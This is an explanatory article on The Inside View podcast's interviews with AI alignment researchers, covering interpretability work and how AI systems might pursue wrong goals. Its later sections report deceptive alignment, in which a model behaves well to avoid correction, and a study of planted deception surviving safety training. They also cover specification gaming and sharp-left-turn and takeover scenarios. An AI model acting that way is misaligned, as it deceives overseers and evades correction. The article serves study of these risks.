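# The Inside View podcast's interviews with AI alignment researchers

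## What is The Inside View, and which alignment researchers did it interview?

*The Inside View* is an interview podcast about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the risk that AI systems kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to recover. Michaël Trazzi launched it on 25 April 2021 with a 25-minute episode called "Does the world really need another podcast?". LanguaTalk lists 55 entries from that day to August 2024, including one re-upload. The most technical episodes are long conversations with alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

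Trazzi is a former AI safety researcher from Saint-Cloud, France, according to *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay based on a conversation with him. Briefly's version of the essay adds that he studied computer science and AI in Paris, then moved into media through a YouTube channel and the podcast.

The podcast's name comes from forecasting. On the show's website, Trazzi gives the first definition that Google returned, in which the inside view means predicting from the details of a problem and the outside view means predicting from how similar past situations turned out. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view if they add up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiles, and the outside view if they ask how long their friends' kitchens took. The outside view usually works better for kitchens. It is harder to apply to AI because there are no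 earlier cases of people building machines more capable than themselves, so forecasters first have to argue over which cases count as similar. (Trazzi's show notes mention both the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons.) But an inside view can be detailed and fluent and still be wrong, and a listener without the speaker's training has little to check it against.

Trazzi says he wants to give people a place to discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI. One guest, Breandan Considine, was a PhD student at McGill University who was much more optimistic than most alignment researchers. Introducing him, Trazzi wrote that he sometimes invites guests with different inside views so that people in AI can talk to each other and coordinate better. He also wrote that he disagreed with many of Considine's assumptions.

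### Terms that the guests take for granted

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights determine what the network does, and no engineer picks them by hand. A training algorithm runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the "loss"), and makes a small change to each weight to reduce the loss. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. The result can be a very capable system that its makers cannot read the way they could read a program someone wrote line by line.

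A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Doing this well requires grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, and the network learns all of these to some degree. Developers then usually train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, to turn it into an assistant. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the standard example when the podcast began. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, a few weeks before three of the show's best-known interviews.

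Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is hard partly because developers can reward good answers during training but cannot write an intention into the weights, so a network may produce good answers for reasons nobody wanted. For example, a model that learns from human ratings may learn to be right or to tell the raters what they like to hear, and these behaviors look much the same on questions where the raters know the answer.

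A research agenda is a line of work with its own problem, method and account of how success would reduce the risk. That account distinguishes it from an ordinary research programme in machine learning, where a researcher can study something because it is interesting or useful. David Krueger, who was an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge when Trazzi interviewed him, found the term "very grandiose" and said that machine-learning researchers of his seniority would more often speak of a few research directions.

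A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Krueger sketched part of one in *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023). In his scenario, an AI system does one narrow job, such as running a household robot that has never been outside the house. It has many possible models of how the world works but no data to choose among them. Then it gets out, because it decides to explore, somebody makes a mistake, or somebody releases it deliberately. New observations rule out most of the models, and the system becomes much more intelligent very quickly.

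Laying the story out like this lets other people criticize it one step at a time, as Krueger did with an older story popular on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. In that story, a superintelligence answers one yes-or-no question a day and has no other contact with the world. It notices tiny rounding errors in the hardware it runs on, works out from them what the outside world must be like, and plans its escape. Krueger had the opposite intuition, but he thought the useful thing was to test the intuitions with experiments on how much an AI system can infer about the world from very limited data.

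### How an episode works

A typical long episode lasts about two hours and is available as video, audio and a transcript. Trazzi divides the conversation with time-stamped headings, and from 2022 onwards many of these are whole claims. The notes for a discussion between the researchers Alan Chan and Max Kaufmann, for instance, include "Passing Evals Doesn't Guarantee Safety" ("evals" are tests of what a model can or will do). The headings make the conversation easy to search, but they are Trazzi's condensed versions of what guests said. One heading for Curtis Huebner, then head of alignment at the open-source research collective EleutherAI, flatly gives the probability of doom as 90%, though this was Huebner's personal estimate.

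Some of the interview questions come from Twitter. The policy researcher Markus Anderljung spent about 25 minutes on them. The last half-hour of the episode with Owain Evans also opens with Twitter questions, and it covers whether his own research could speed up the development of more capable AI.

Trazzi also posted highlights from several interviews on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The Krueger post arranges quotations under headings, each with a link to its place in the transcript. The EA Forum version, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, adds a note recommending the interview for what it suggests about explaining alignment to machine-learning researchers and funding the work.

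Trazzi published some episodes months after recording them, so their dates can mislead. He recorded Aran Komatsuzaki, a co-author of the open language model GPT-J, in June 2022 but published the conversation in July 2023, after a long editing delay. Siméon Campos's episode waited from October 2022 to April 2023, so listeners heard about GPT-3 a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Trazzi mentions these delays in the notes. He released a burst of short episodes in July and August 2023 because he had challenged himself to publish a video every day, though he missed some days.

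### The interviews with alignment researchers

The nine main interviews come to almost 17 hours, and their median length is two hours.

| Guest | Date | Length | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | 8 June 2021 | 1 h 44 min | Inner alignment: getting a trained model to adopt its training objective |
| Ethan Perez | 24 August 2022 | 2 h 1 min | Finding failures in language models automatically, and correcting models with written feedback |
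| David Krueger | 7 January 2023 | 2 h 45 min | Several directions on how deep learning systems fail and generalise, alongside work on coordination |
| Victoria Krakovna | 12 January 2023 | 1 h 52 min | Threat models, and the ways in which AI systems end up with the wrong goals |
| Collin Burns | 17 January 2023 | 2 h 34 min | Recovering what a language model knows from its internal activity, without human labels |
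| Jesse Hoogland | 6 July 2023 | 43 min | Following a network's development in training, to catch new abilities as they form |
| Neel Nanda | 21 September 2023 | 2 h 4 min | Mechanistic interpretability: reverse-engineering the algorithms that networks learn |
| Evan Hubinger | 12 February 2024 | 52 min | Testing whether safety training removes deception that researchers planted in a model |
| Owain Evans | 23 August 2024 | 2 h 15 min | Measuring what models know about themselves and what they infer from scattered training data |

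LanguaTalk and the podcast directory that carries Trazzi's *The Inside View* list the same dates and lengths for the episodes that appear in both. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, is a communicator rather than a researcher. His episode, published on 19 August 2022, runs 2 hours 51 minutes, longer than any in the table.

Perez came on the show three months after Ethan Caballero, a master's student at the Montreal AI institute Mila. The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need* is a full transcript of Caballero's episode. The slogan "scale is all you need" meant that making models bigger, with more data and more computing power, would be enough. Trazzi presented Perez as offering the reply that alignment is what you need. Perez, a research scientist at Anthropic, had recently helped to launch the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which language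 models get *worse* as they grow. Such tasks matter because models get better at nearly all other tasks as they grow. If a bigger model does worse, it is probably because training rewards something slightly different from what people want, and the bigger model is better at doing what training rewards.

The episode also covered two methods from Perez's earlier work. In the first, one language model writes large numbers of test questions for another, and a classifier flags the harmful answers, so that developers find failures before users do. In the second, a person responds to a model's answer with a written comment, which carries far more information than a thumbs-up. The model uses the comment to revise the answer, and developers train the model on good revisions.

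The prize turned up a small number of real cases. The organisers selected 11 tasks from 99 submissions, according to *Ethan Perez*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI. Perez was still working on the theme in July 2025, when he published on "Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" (test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering). According to his forum profile, also titled *Ethan Perez*, he started the agenda on "model organisms of misalignment", in which researchers deliberately build models with a particular flaw to study it. Hubinger's 2024 interview is about an experiment of that kind.

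Hoogland's subject is singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that can handle the loss landscapes of neural networks. Such a landscape has one direction for every weight in the network, and its height represents error, so training is a walk downhill. Many different settings of the weights give exactly the same behaviour, so the low ground is full of flat valleys and crossings where ordinary statistical theory breaks down. Singular learning theory describes a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. As the amount of data grows, the favoured solution can change suddenly from one kind to another. Physicists call this kind of sudden change a phase transition, and Hoogland's example was iron, which becomes magnetic all at once when it cools past a critical temperature.

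In developmental interpretability, the programme Hoogland built on this theory, researchers would look for such transitions during training. The hope is that an ability like deception causes a detectable change when it first forms, while developers could still step in. This would work only if dangerous abilities arise in distinct transitions and researchers can tell those transitions from harmless ones. In mid-2023 the programme was very new, and both were open questions.

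Krueger fits the table least well, and not only because he objected to the word "agenda". He had hired people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, and let his seven PhD students find their own directions. He was also pessimistic about the technical approaches that the other guests were pursuing. He thought alignment methods would keep improving, but the standard for being safe from an existential catastrophe was so high that "I don't think we're going to get there." He therefore thought people would have to be able to agree not to build or release certain systems. Such agreement would need wide support in academia and beyond, and he saw machine-learning researchers and the existential-safety community failing to understand one another.

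Krueger thought most of the risk came after the research stage, in development and deployment, where a company can always trade some safety for performance, however good the available methods are. Many others in the field worried most about too little safety research. His view is a judgement about incentives that no experiment on a model would settle. If he was right, the other agendas in the table can make a disaster less likely but cannot prevent one on their own. Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal and Mila, where his work includes governance and advocacy as well as technical research, according to MATS's *David Krueger*.

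Trazzi also interviewed governance researchers such as Shahar Avin and Katja Grace, scaling enthusiasts such as Caballero, and sceptics such as the neuroscientist Blake Richards, who argued that artificial general intelligence is not a coherent concept. Trazzi recommends the episodes with Burns, Krueger and Nanda to newcomers interested in alignment research.

By then Trazzi was seeking donations on the funding site Manifund for a project called *Making 52 AI Alignment Video Explainers and Podcasts*, which he has since closed. As of June 2026, the latest audio episode of *The Inside View* on Apple Podcasts was the August 2024 interview with Evans. Trazzi turned to a documentary about SB-1047, a California bill on AI safety, and then to short videos for TikTok and YouTube. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters (The San Francisco Standard,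 2025). In March 2026 he announced, in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, a march on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask their chief executives whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same. Krueger was part of the coalition behind the march.

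## What did the interviews explain about looking inside AI models?

A network can give good answers for the wrong reasons, so two of the researchers in the table above, Neel Nanda and Collin Burns, study its activations as well as its answers. Activations are the numbers a network's units pass on as it processes an input. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, has the more demanding programme. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, the transcript of the 2023 episode, he defines his field as reverse-engineering the algorithm a trained network has learned. He calls the existence of such an algorithm a "bold hypothesis", since most machine learning research treats networks as black boxes. But he thinks training favours algorithms that are easy to build out of a network's parts, and he expects people to be able to understand them.

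Nanda thinks this matters to alignment mainly because a model could be deceptive. A capable enough deceiver would pass every test that an aligned system passes, so he expects that at some point interpreting a system will be the only way to tell the two apart. He also mentions more modest uses, such as helping human raters check that a model got the right answer for the right reason, or showing policymakers a model that looks aligned but isn't. He cautions that success is uncertain, saying, "Anyone who's counting on us to solve it should please not."

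### Addition by rotation

His main example is a small network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. You can get the same answer by turning a wheel 5/7 of the way round and then another 4/7. The wheel makes one full turn plus 2/7 of another, so it stops at the position for 2.

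Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a network doing this modulo 113. It was a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w is some whole number k of 113ths of a turn. Its middle part multiplies these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using identities from school trigonometry:

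cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the network then turns back by c and takes cos(w(a + b − c)) as the score. The right answer scores 1, the maximum.

Nanda was impressed that training had found sine curves at all, but he was a little impatient with people who marvelled that a network had learned trigonometry. The network receives only 113 different inputs, so it needs just 113 values of each function in a lookup table.

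One circle is not enough, because the right answer scores barely higher than its neighbours. If the answer is 13, 12 and 14 score nearly as high, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The network therefore uses several circles at different speeds and adds up the scores. Nanda and colleagues found five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the k = 14 circle, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 out of a possible 1. But if all five circles count equally, its total is only about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

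The evidence for this account is unusually good, because the team tested it by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with the formulas their account predicted, and the error rose by only 3%.

That establishes what this network does, but other networks can learn a different algorithm. Later researchers named Nanda's algorithm the "Clock" and found a second one, the "Pizza". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a Clock adds the two angles, while a Pizza adds the arrows from the centre to the two points.

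Nanda's other example comes from real language models. Suppose a text contains "Neel Nanda" and later reaches "Neel" again. A component called an induction head looks back to the word that followed the earlier "Neel" and makes "Nanda" a more likely prediction. The head compares the current word with each earlier word separately, without information about which words are adjacent, so an earlier layer must first attach to each word a record of the word before it. Researchers found these heads in a two-layer toy model and then in models with up to 13 billion weights, and Nanda himself had also found them in DeepMind's 70-billion-weight Chinchilla. This is his best evidence that tiny models can teach us about large ones.

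### Grokking

The addition network also helped to explain grokking. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and fails on everything else. Then, if training simply continues on the same data, it abruptly starts to get unseen examples right. (Nanda repeats a story that the discoverers noticed this because they left a failed run going over a weekend. He doesn't know whether it is true.)

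Nanda and colleagues found that the abruptness is misleading. They divided training into three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network learns the training pairs by rote |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation algorithm gradually takes over on the training pairs, while performance on unseen pairs stays poor |
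| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade, and performance on unseen pairs shoots up |

Nothing seems to happen from outside during the middle phase, circuit formation, so the team tracked it with a measure called excluded loss. They deleted the five rotation frequencies from the network's output and measured the error on the *training* pairs. This barely affects a network that has memorised its answers, but it ruins the performance of one that relies on rotation. Early in training, excluded loss was about as low as ordinary training loss. During circuit formation, it rose until it was worse than random guessing, while ordinary training loss stayed very low.

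Nanda attributed the network's switch of methods, which happens even though its training answers are already perfect, to weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights. He told Trazzi that part of this explanation was a guess. Memorising is easier to reach but needs larger weights. The rotation algorithm does the same job with smaller ones, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards it. The leftover memorised answers still outweigh the algorithm's output on unseen pairs, so performance on those pairs jumps only once the memorised answers are gone.

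If dangerous abilities also form gradually while the curve stays flat, developers might be able to detect them early. But the team had to know the finished algorithm before they could define excluded loss, and they said they could not predict when the jump would come.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) went much further in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. Their main task was combining permutations of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible shufflings, the network had to identify the single shuffling that has the same effect as doing both in turn. From the multiplication table alone, they computed a 16-dimensional subspace of the network's 120-dimensional embedding space in which a general solution should lie. Ordinary runs took a median of 64,050 steps to grok. When they confined the embeddings to that subspace from the start, the median fell to 150, and the network grokked even without weight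 decay. They also started some runs partway towards the subspace and used them to predict how long ordinary runs would take, with an error of 1.4%.

So for these tasks, researchers can now predict what a network will learn and roughly when. But the calculation requires a complete mathematical description of the task, and nobody has one for an ability like deception.

### Superposition

Language models are harder to interpret than the addition network, partly because their individual neurons often respond to unrelated things. Nanda's example is a neuron that responds to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Barack Obama and list variables in Python code. The likely reason is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects, such as "this is about the Eiffel Tower". Perhaps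 fifty neurons respond to Yudkowsky, and each also responds to a different set of a hundred other people. When all fifty fire together, their effects add up for Yudkowsky but are spread thinly across everyone else.

Overlap between features causes errors when the features are present together. For example, three features can be arrows in a flat plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a unit that turns negative numbers into zero recovers the right answer exactly. If the first two are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of those two looks half as strong as it is.

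And rare features almost never coincide. If two independent features each occur with probability p, exactly one occurs with probability 2p(1 − p), and both occur with probability p². At p = 0.01 these come to 0.0198 and 0.0001, so the harmless case is 198 times as common as the harmful one. At p = 0.5 it is only twice as common. (Nanda's spoken formula in the interview, 2p − p², is the chance that at least one occurs.)

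In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that Nanda admired, tiny networks overlapped their features more as the features became rarer, and arranged them in triangles and tetrahedra. Nanda bet that most of this geometry would not turn up in real models. But he and one of his mentees, Wes Gurnee, had found some evidence of superposition in real ones, in neurons that detect compound terms such as "social security" and "blood pressure". No word can end both terms, so a model can overlap the two detectors without interference between them. Nanda called superposition probably the biggest open problem in the field. Until it was solved, researchers could not break a model into parts that they could understand one at a time.

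### What a probe can and cannot show

If features are directions in the space of activations, an easy way to look for one is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations. Nanda explained the appeal and weakness of linear probes with a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network received only the list of moves so far, but the original researchers found that it tracked the state of the board. Many people took this as evidence that predicting the next item in a sequence can produce a real model of the world. Oddly, linear probes for "this square is black" had failed, and the researchers had needed more complicated ones.

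Nanda found that linear probes worked if they tested whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This is a more useful way to represent the board because the network predicts moves for both sides. The earlier probes had failed because they looked for a category that people use but the network did not.

A successful probe can mislead too. It shows that the information is there, but Nanda stressed that this is a correlation, with no guarantee that the network uses the information. A powerful enough probe may even work out the answer by itself. GPT-3, used as a probe on a very stupid language model, could tell nouns from verbs whatever that model had learned. So the probe should be simple. To establish that a network uses a feature, researchers have to alter the feature and see whether the output changes, as Nanda's team did with the five frequencies.

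### Burns's search for what a model takes to be true

Burns, then a PhD student at Berkeley, wanted to probe models for truth without using human labels, because, he told Trazzi, human feedback will fail once models become more capable than the people who judge them. True text tends to follow true text, so tracking what is accurate should help a model predict text. Perhaps one could read that information from the model's activations, regardless of its output.

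Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". They give the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations. They subtract the average "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation, to remove the obvious difference between the two texts. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, p₁ for "Yes" and p₂ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two terms as small as possible:

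- Consistency: (p₁ − (1 − p₂))². A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1.
- Confidence: the smaller of p₁ and p₂, squared. Without this, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything and be perfectly consistent.

For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give no penalty, and neither do 0 and 1. The method therefore sorts questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes", and the published accuracies use whichever labelling scores better.

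The team tried this on six models and ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Average accuracy was 71.2%, against 67.2% for the best version of simply asking the model. (The averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the datasets.) A probe trained *with* the correct labels did much better, at 83.7%. The most suggestive result came from prompts full of wrong answers, which clearly misled only one model. The accuracy of that model's stated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's held up at 83.8%. But a prefix of *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the wrong answers. The team also did not test a model that was actively lying.

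A year later, colleagues of Nanda's at Google DeepMind raised a more basic objection. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a perfect score on Burns's two terms. The probe only has to output 1 and 0 where the property holds, and 0 and 1 where it doesn't, so a perfect score doesn't show that the probe tracks truth.

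The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the team tested whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probe's accuracy on whether a review was positive dropped to 50%, which is chance, and in many runs it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe learned to predict her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concede that it may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. They also found that a standard statistical method that ignores consistency made much the same predictions as the probe. There was a hint of this in Burns's own results, where a method of that kind had scored 70.1%.

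Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and superposition would give it room to do so. I find no answer to this objection in Burns's paper.

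Nanda had already more or less identified the problem when Trazzi asked him to compare the two approaches. He described his own as a very ambitious bet that people can really understand these systems, which might turn out to be impossible. He saw Burns's as the kind of simple thing it would be embarrassing not to have tried. It took few resources, scaled easily and seemed to tell you something, but it came with no detailed explanation of how the probe tracks what you want it to track, and the Banana experiment shows what can go wrong without one.

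### The rebuttal that Nanda had not read

A detailed explanation of a network can also be wrong. Nanda, Bilal Chughtai and Lawrence Chan had extended the rotation idea to permutations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). You can represent each permutation of five objects by a four-by-four matrix, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one permutation after the other. They claimed that networks store these matrices and multiply them. Nanda told Trazzi that there was apparently a "fairly compelling rebuttal", which he had not yet read, and that it would be rather embarrassing if they had misunderstood the algorithm.

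He probably meant work that Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) published that December as *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They thank Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. They trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial one-dimensional case. They instead found neurons that test simple facts, such as whether the combined permutation puts object 1 in position 5. Each of the two permutations contributes a number, and the numbers cancel to zero exactly when the fact holds. Twenty-five such tests are enough to identify any permutation.

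Their best evidence was an odd prediction that proved correct. The network's units output zero for any negative sum, so each neuron misses half of the cases in which the numbers fail to cancel, and the network needs extra neurons to catch them. If this explanation is right, replacing the units with ones that ignore the sum's sign should improve the network. The replacement did improve it, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

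Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had overlooked, which let them combine parts of the two accounts. They also argued for a stricter test, that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy faster than by trying every input. Their explanation produced a guarantee three times faster than trying every input, and for 45% of the networks they had trained, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. Getting this far took three teams, even though the network had only one layer and mathematicians completely understand the task.

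### The ambitious bet since 2023

This makes Nanda's most hopeful remark in the interview look optimistic. Asked how far interpretability could go, he guessed that people could in theory answer most reasonable questions about why GPT-4 did something or whether it was capable of it. He thought the obstacle was that researchers were still bad at interpretability, not that the models were impossible to understand. He expected serious difficulty only with systems that had discovered the equivalent of 22nd-century physics. His guess is hard to refute because he said "in theory", but it fared badly as a research plan. By September 2025, Nanda himself thought the hope of full understanding had not been realized.

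Work in 2026 has continued on a smaller scale. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies the addition paper's methods to multiplication modulo a number. If you write each number as a power of a suitable base, you can multiply by adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹, which is 6.

Researchers also have results on working language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Nanda hoped for this sort of result, an algorithm inside a real model that people can follow. It gives some reason to trust the model on sums that nobody has tested, but only while the model keeps using that mechanism. The finding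 covers one of the thousands of skills that such a model has.

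## What did the interviews explain about how an AI could come to pursue the wrong goals?

Nanda wanted to see inside networks partly because a deceptive model would pass every test of its behaviour. But developers choose what they train a model to do, so why would it have a different goal to hide? Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had been writing about this when Trazzi interviewed her. The subtitle of The Inside View's *Victoria Krakovna* (2023), "AGI Ruin, Sharp Left Turn, Paradigms of AI Alignment", lists the subjects of three of her posts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.)

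### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

In specification gaming, an AI system satisfies the literal objective in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna keeps a list of cases, including a well-known one from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the AI to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, so it kept circling and hitting the same targets.

Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI trained on a correct objective competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Krakovna's example is a game in which an AI runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put it somewhere else, the AI ran past it to the end.

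The two failures differ in how the AI scored. The boat scored very well, so its designers had to fix the reward. The coin game's reward was fine, and the AI would have scored lower for missing the coin, but no training level had separated "get the coin" from "go to the end". In a 2022 post quoted in *Lessons from Victoria Krakovna*, Krakovna blamed goal misgeneralization on this kind of underspecification and recommended more diverse training data. She expected specification gaming to get worse as systems got better at optimising for the wrong goal.

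In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna called the evidence strong for specification gaming, with over 70 examples, and weaker for goal misgeneralization. She thought it was often a judgement call whether a language model had gamed the objective or simply failed at the task. She had also so far seen no convincing evidence that language models pursued goals at all.

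### Hubinger on inner alignment and deception

Evan Hubinger had described a similar failure to Trazzi in 2021, when he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his example, you train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then give it large mazes with the arrow in a random place. The model may get lost, or it may solve the maze and reach the exit as you wanted. Hubinger worried about a third outcome, in which the model navigates the large mazes expertly but goes to the arrow, so it has kept its skill but uses it for something you never asked for.

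Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to adopt its training objective, though Hubinger used the term only for models that search by comparing possible actions against an internal objective. A simple game-playing network probably doesn't search and may just have learned to run to the right. Whether a given model searches is an empirical question, and he hoped researchers would eventually answer it by examining the model's internal workings.

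Hubinger drew a comparison with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who care about proxies for that, such as sex, status and their children. He pointed out that if people wanted as many genetic descendants as possible, anyone living near a sperm bank would visit it daily. Trazzi objected that a childless mathematician might still help the species to grow. Hubinger replied that evolution selects mainly among individuals, so the objection fails even if the group benefits.

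A model that searches could also reason about its own training. If it has a goal its developers don't share, and predicts that they will modify it when it misbehaves, behaving well would help it keep that goal until they can no longer correct it. Behaving well for this reason is called deceptive alignment. Hubinger concluded that developers would have to inspect a model's internals during training, since rewarding good behaviour also rewards pretending to be aligned. His 2024 episode was about a finding that deceptive behaviour deliberately trained into a model can survive safety training.

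He also thought that one such model could lead to many AI systems with nearly the same alignment, good or bad. Training would become so expensive that competitors would copy whatever had worked first rather than risk an untested method. So the first very powerful system would matter enormously even if progress was slow and many companies had AI.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* that AI systems would at some point start to work well far outside their training environments, but that their alignment would not carry over. He called this a "sharp left turn" and said he was summarising his view rather than arguing for it.

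Krakovna told Trazzi that the idea sounded concerning but vague. Her colleagues at DeepMind turned out to be interpreting it in different ways, and they needed to know whether it was likely enough to change what they worked on. She split it into three claims:

- The system's capabilities improve in a rapid transition, so that it is suddenly quite unlike its earlier self.
- Alignment techniques that worked before the transition stop working.
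- Humans cannot effectively intervene, for example by noticing in time and halting the training, or by learning from warning shots.

In the written version, she and her colleagues make a more cautious claim about speed. They require only that capabilities spread to many domains, and say that a sudden jump would make things worse but isn't necessary.

Krakovna said Soares's account also lacked a mechanism beyond the analogy with human evolution, and her team suggested several. A system might be improving steadily at many skills while one missing capability limits them all. That capability could be situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a model and of its circumstances, because a system that understands its own training and deployment can use everything else it knows to plan around them. Or a system might start learning from notes it writes to itself, faster than training changes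 its weights. Methods that adjust the weights would then have less and less influence on what it does.

The analogy with human evolution is disputed. Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, first uses it to make the case that capabilities generalise farther than alignment, then argues that evolution is not a great analogy for building AGI.

### Move 37

Trazzi asked Krakovna whether an AI would find plans for disempowering humanity in its training data. She doubted that the internet contained any very effective ones. A plan that got past society's defences would require thinking differently from humans, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did when it played Move 37, which she said no human had thought of. But people want this kind of creativity for curing cancer or solving coordination problems. She thought it would be hard to stop a system from finding undesirable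 creative solutions without also removing its ability to solve the problems we care about.

AlphaGo could only play Go, so the example shows that training can produce ideas people lack, but not that a system creative in one field will be creative in a dangerous one. This was still disputed in April 2026, when *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, published on LessWrong, argued that AI companies spend billions of dollars training models for particular skills, and that models improve much faster at those skills than at others. A commenter replied that training can push one skill only a little ahead of the rest, and that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. If the commenter is right, Krakovna's worry still applies.

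One LessWrong reader thought she had overestimated how capable an AI would need to be to take over. The reader argued that society has defended itself poorly against some known dangers, so an AI might not need new ideas, or even to be as clever as the cleverest human. The reader deliberately gave no details, which is sensible but makes the claim hard to assess.

### Pivotal acts

The "AGI ruin" in the episode's subtitle refers to a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, of 43 arguments for expecting AGI to kill everyone. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the arguments, and Krakovna wrote up the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They largely accepted nine, including the claims that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that training on an objective doesn't by itself produce a model that pursues it. They mostly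 rejected four and were divided on another 16, including whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI and whether some alignment problems appear only above a certain level of intelligence.

The ratings are hard to interpret because people often agreed with an argument as worded but not with what Yudkowsky thought it implied about the risk. The post acknowledges this and says two separate scores would have been better.

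One of the four rejected arguments was that somebody must perform a "pivotal act", a decisive intervention that stops anyone from launching an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky argued that a careful developer could build something weak and safe, but others would soon build something stronger. He estimated that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Agreements to hold back would only delay this, since the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. So the leading developer would have to use an AI to stop the rest. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He didn't recommend this, but he thought it showed roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. A system that powerful could also kill everyone if its alignment failed.

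Krakovna called deploying your own AGI to stop everyone else's "a very risky and bad idea", and the case for it assumes that nothing else would work. She thought cooperation between Western AI companies was possible and worth trying. Global cooperation would be harder but might not be necessary. The disagreement is therefore largely about politics, and Yudkowsky's conclusion is much weaker if governments and companies can hold back for long enough.

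Some people at DeepMind also doubt that badly wrong goals are the default outcome. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment there, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he knew of no particularly compelling argument for it. He does find it plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

### What models know about themselves

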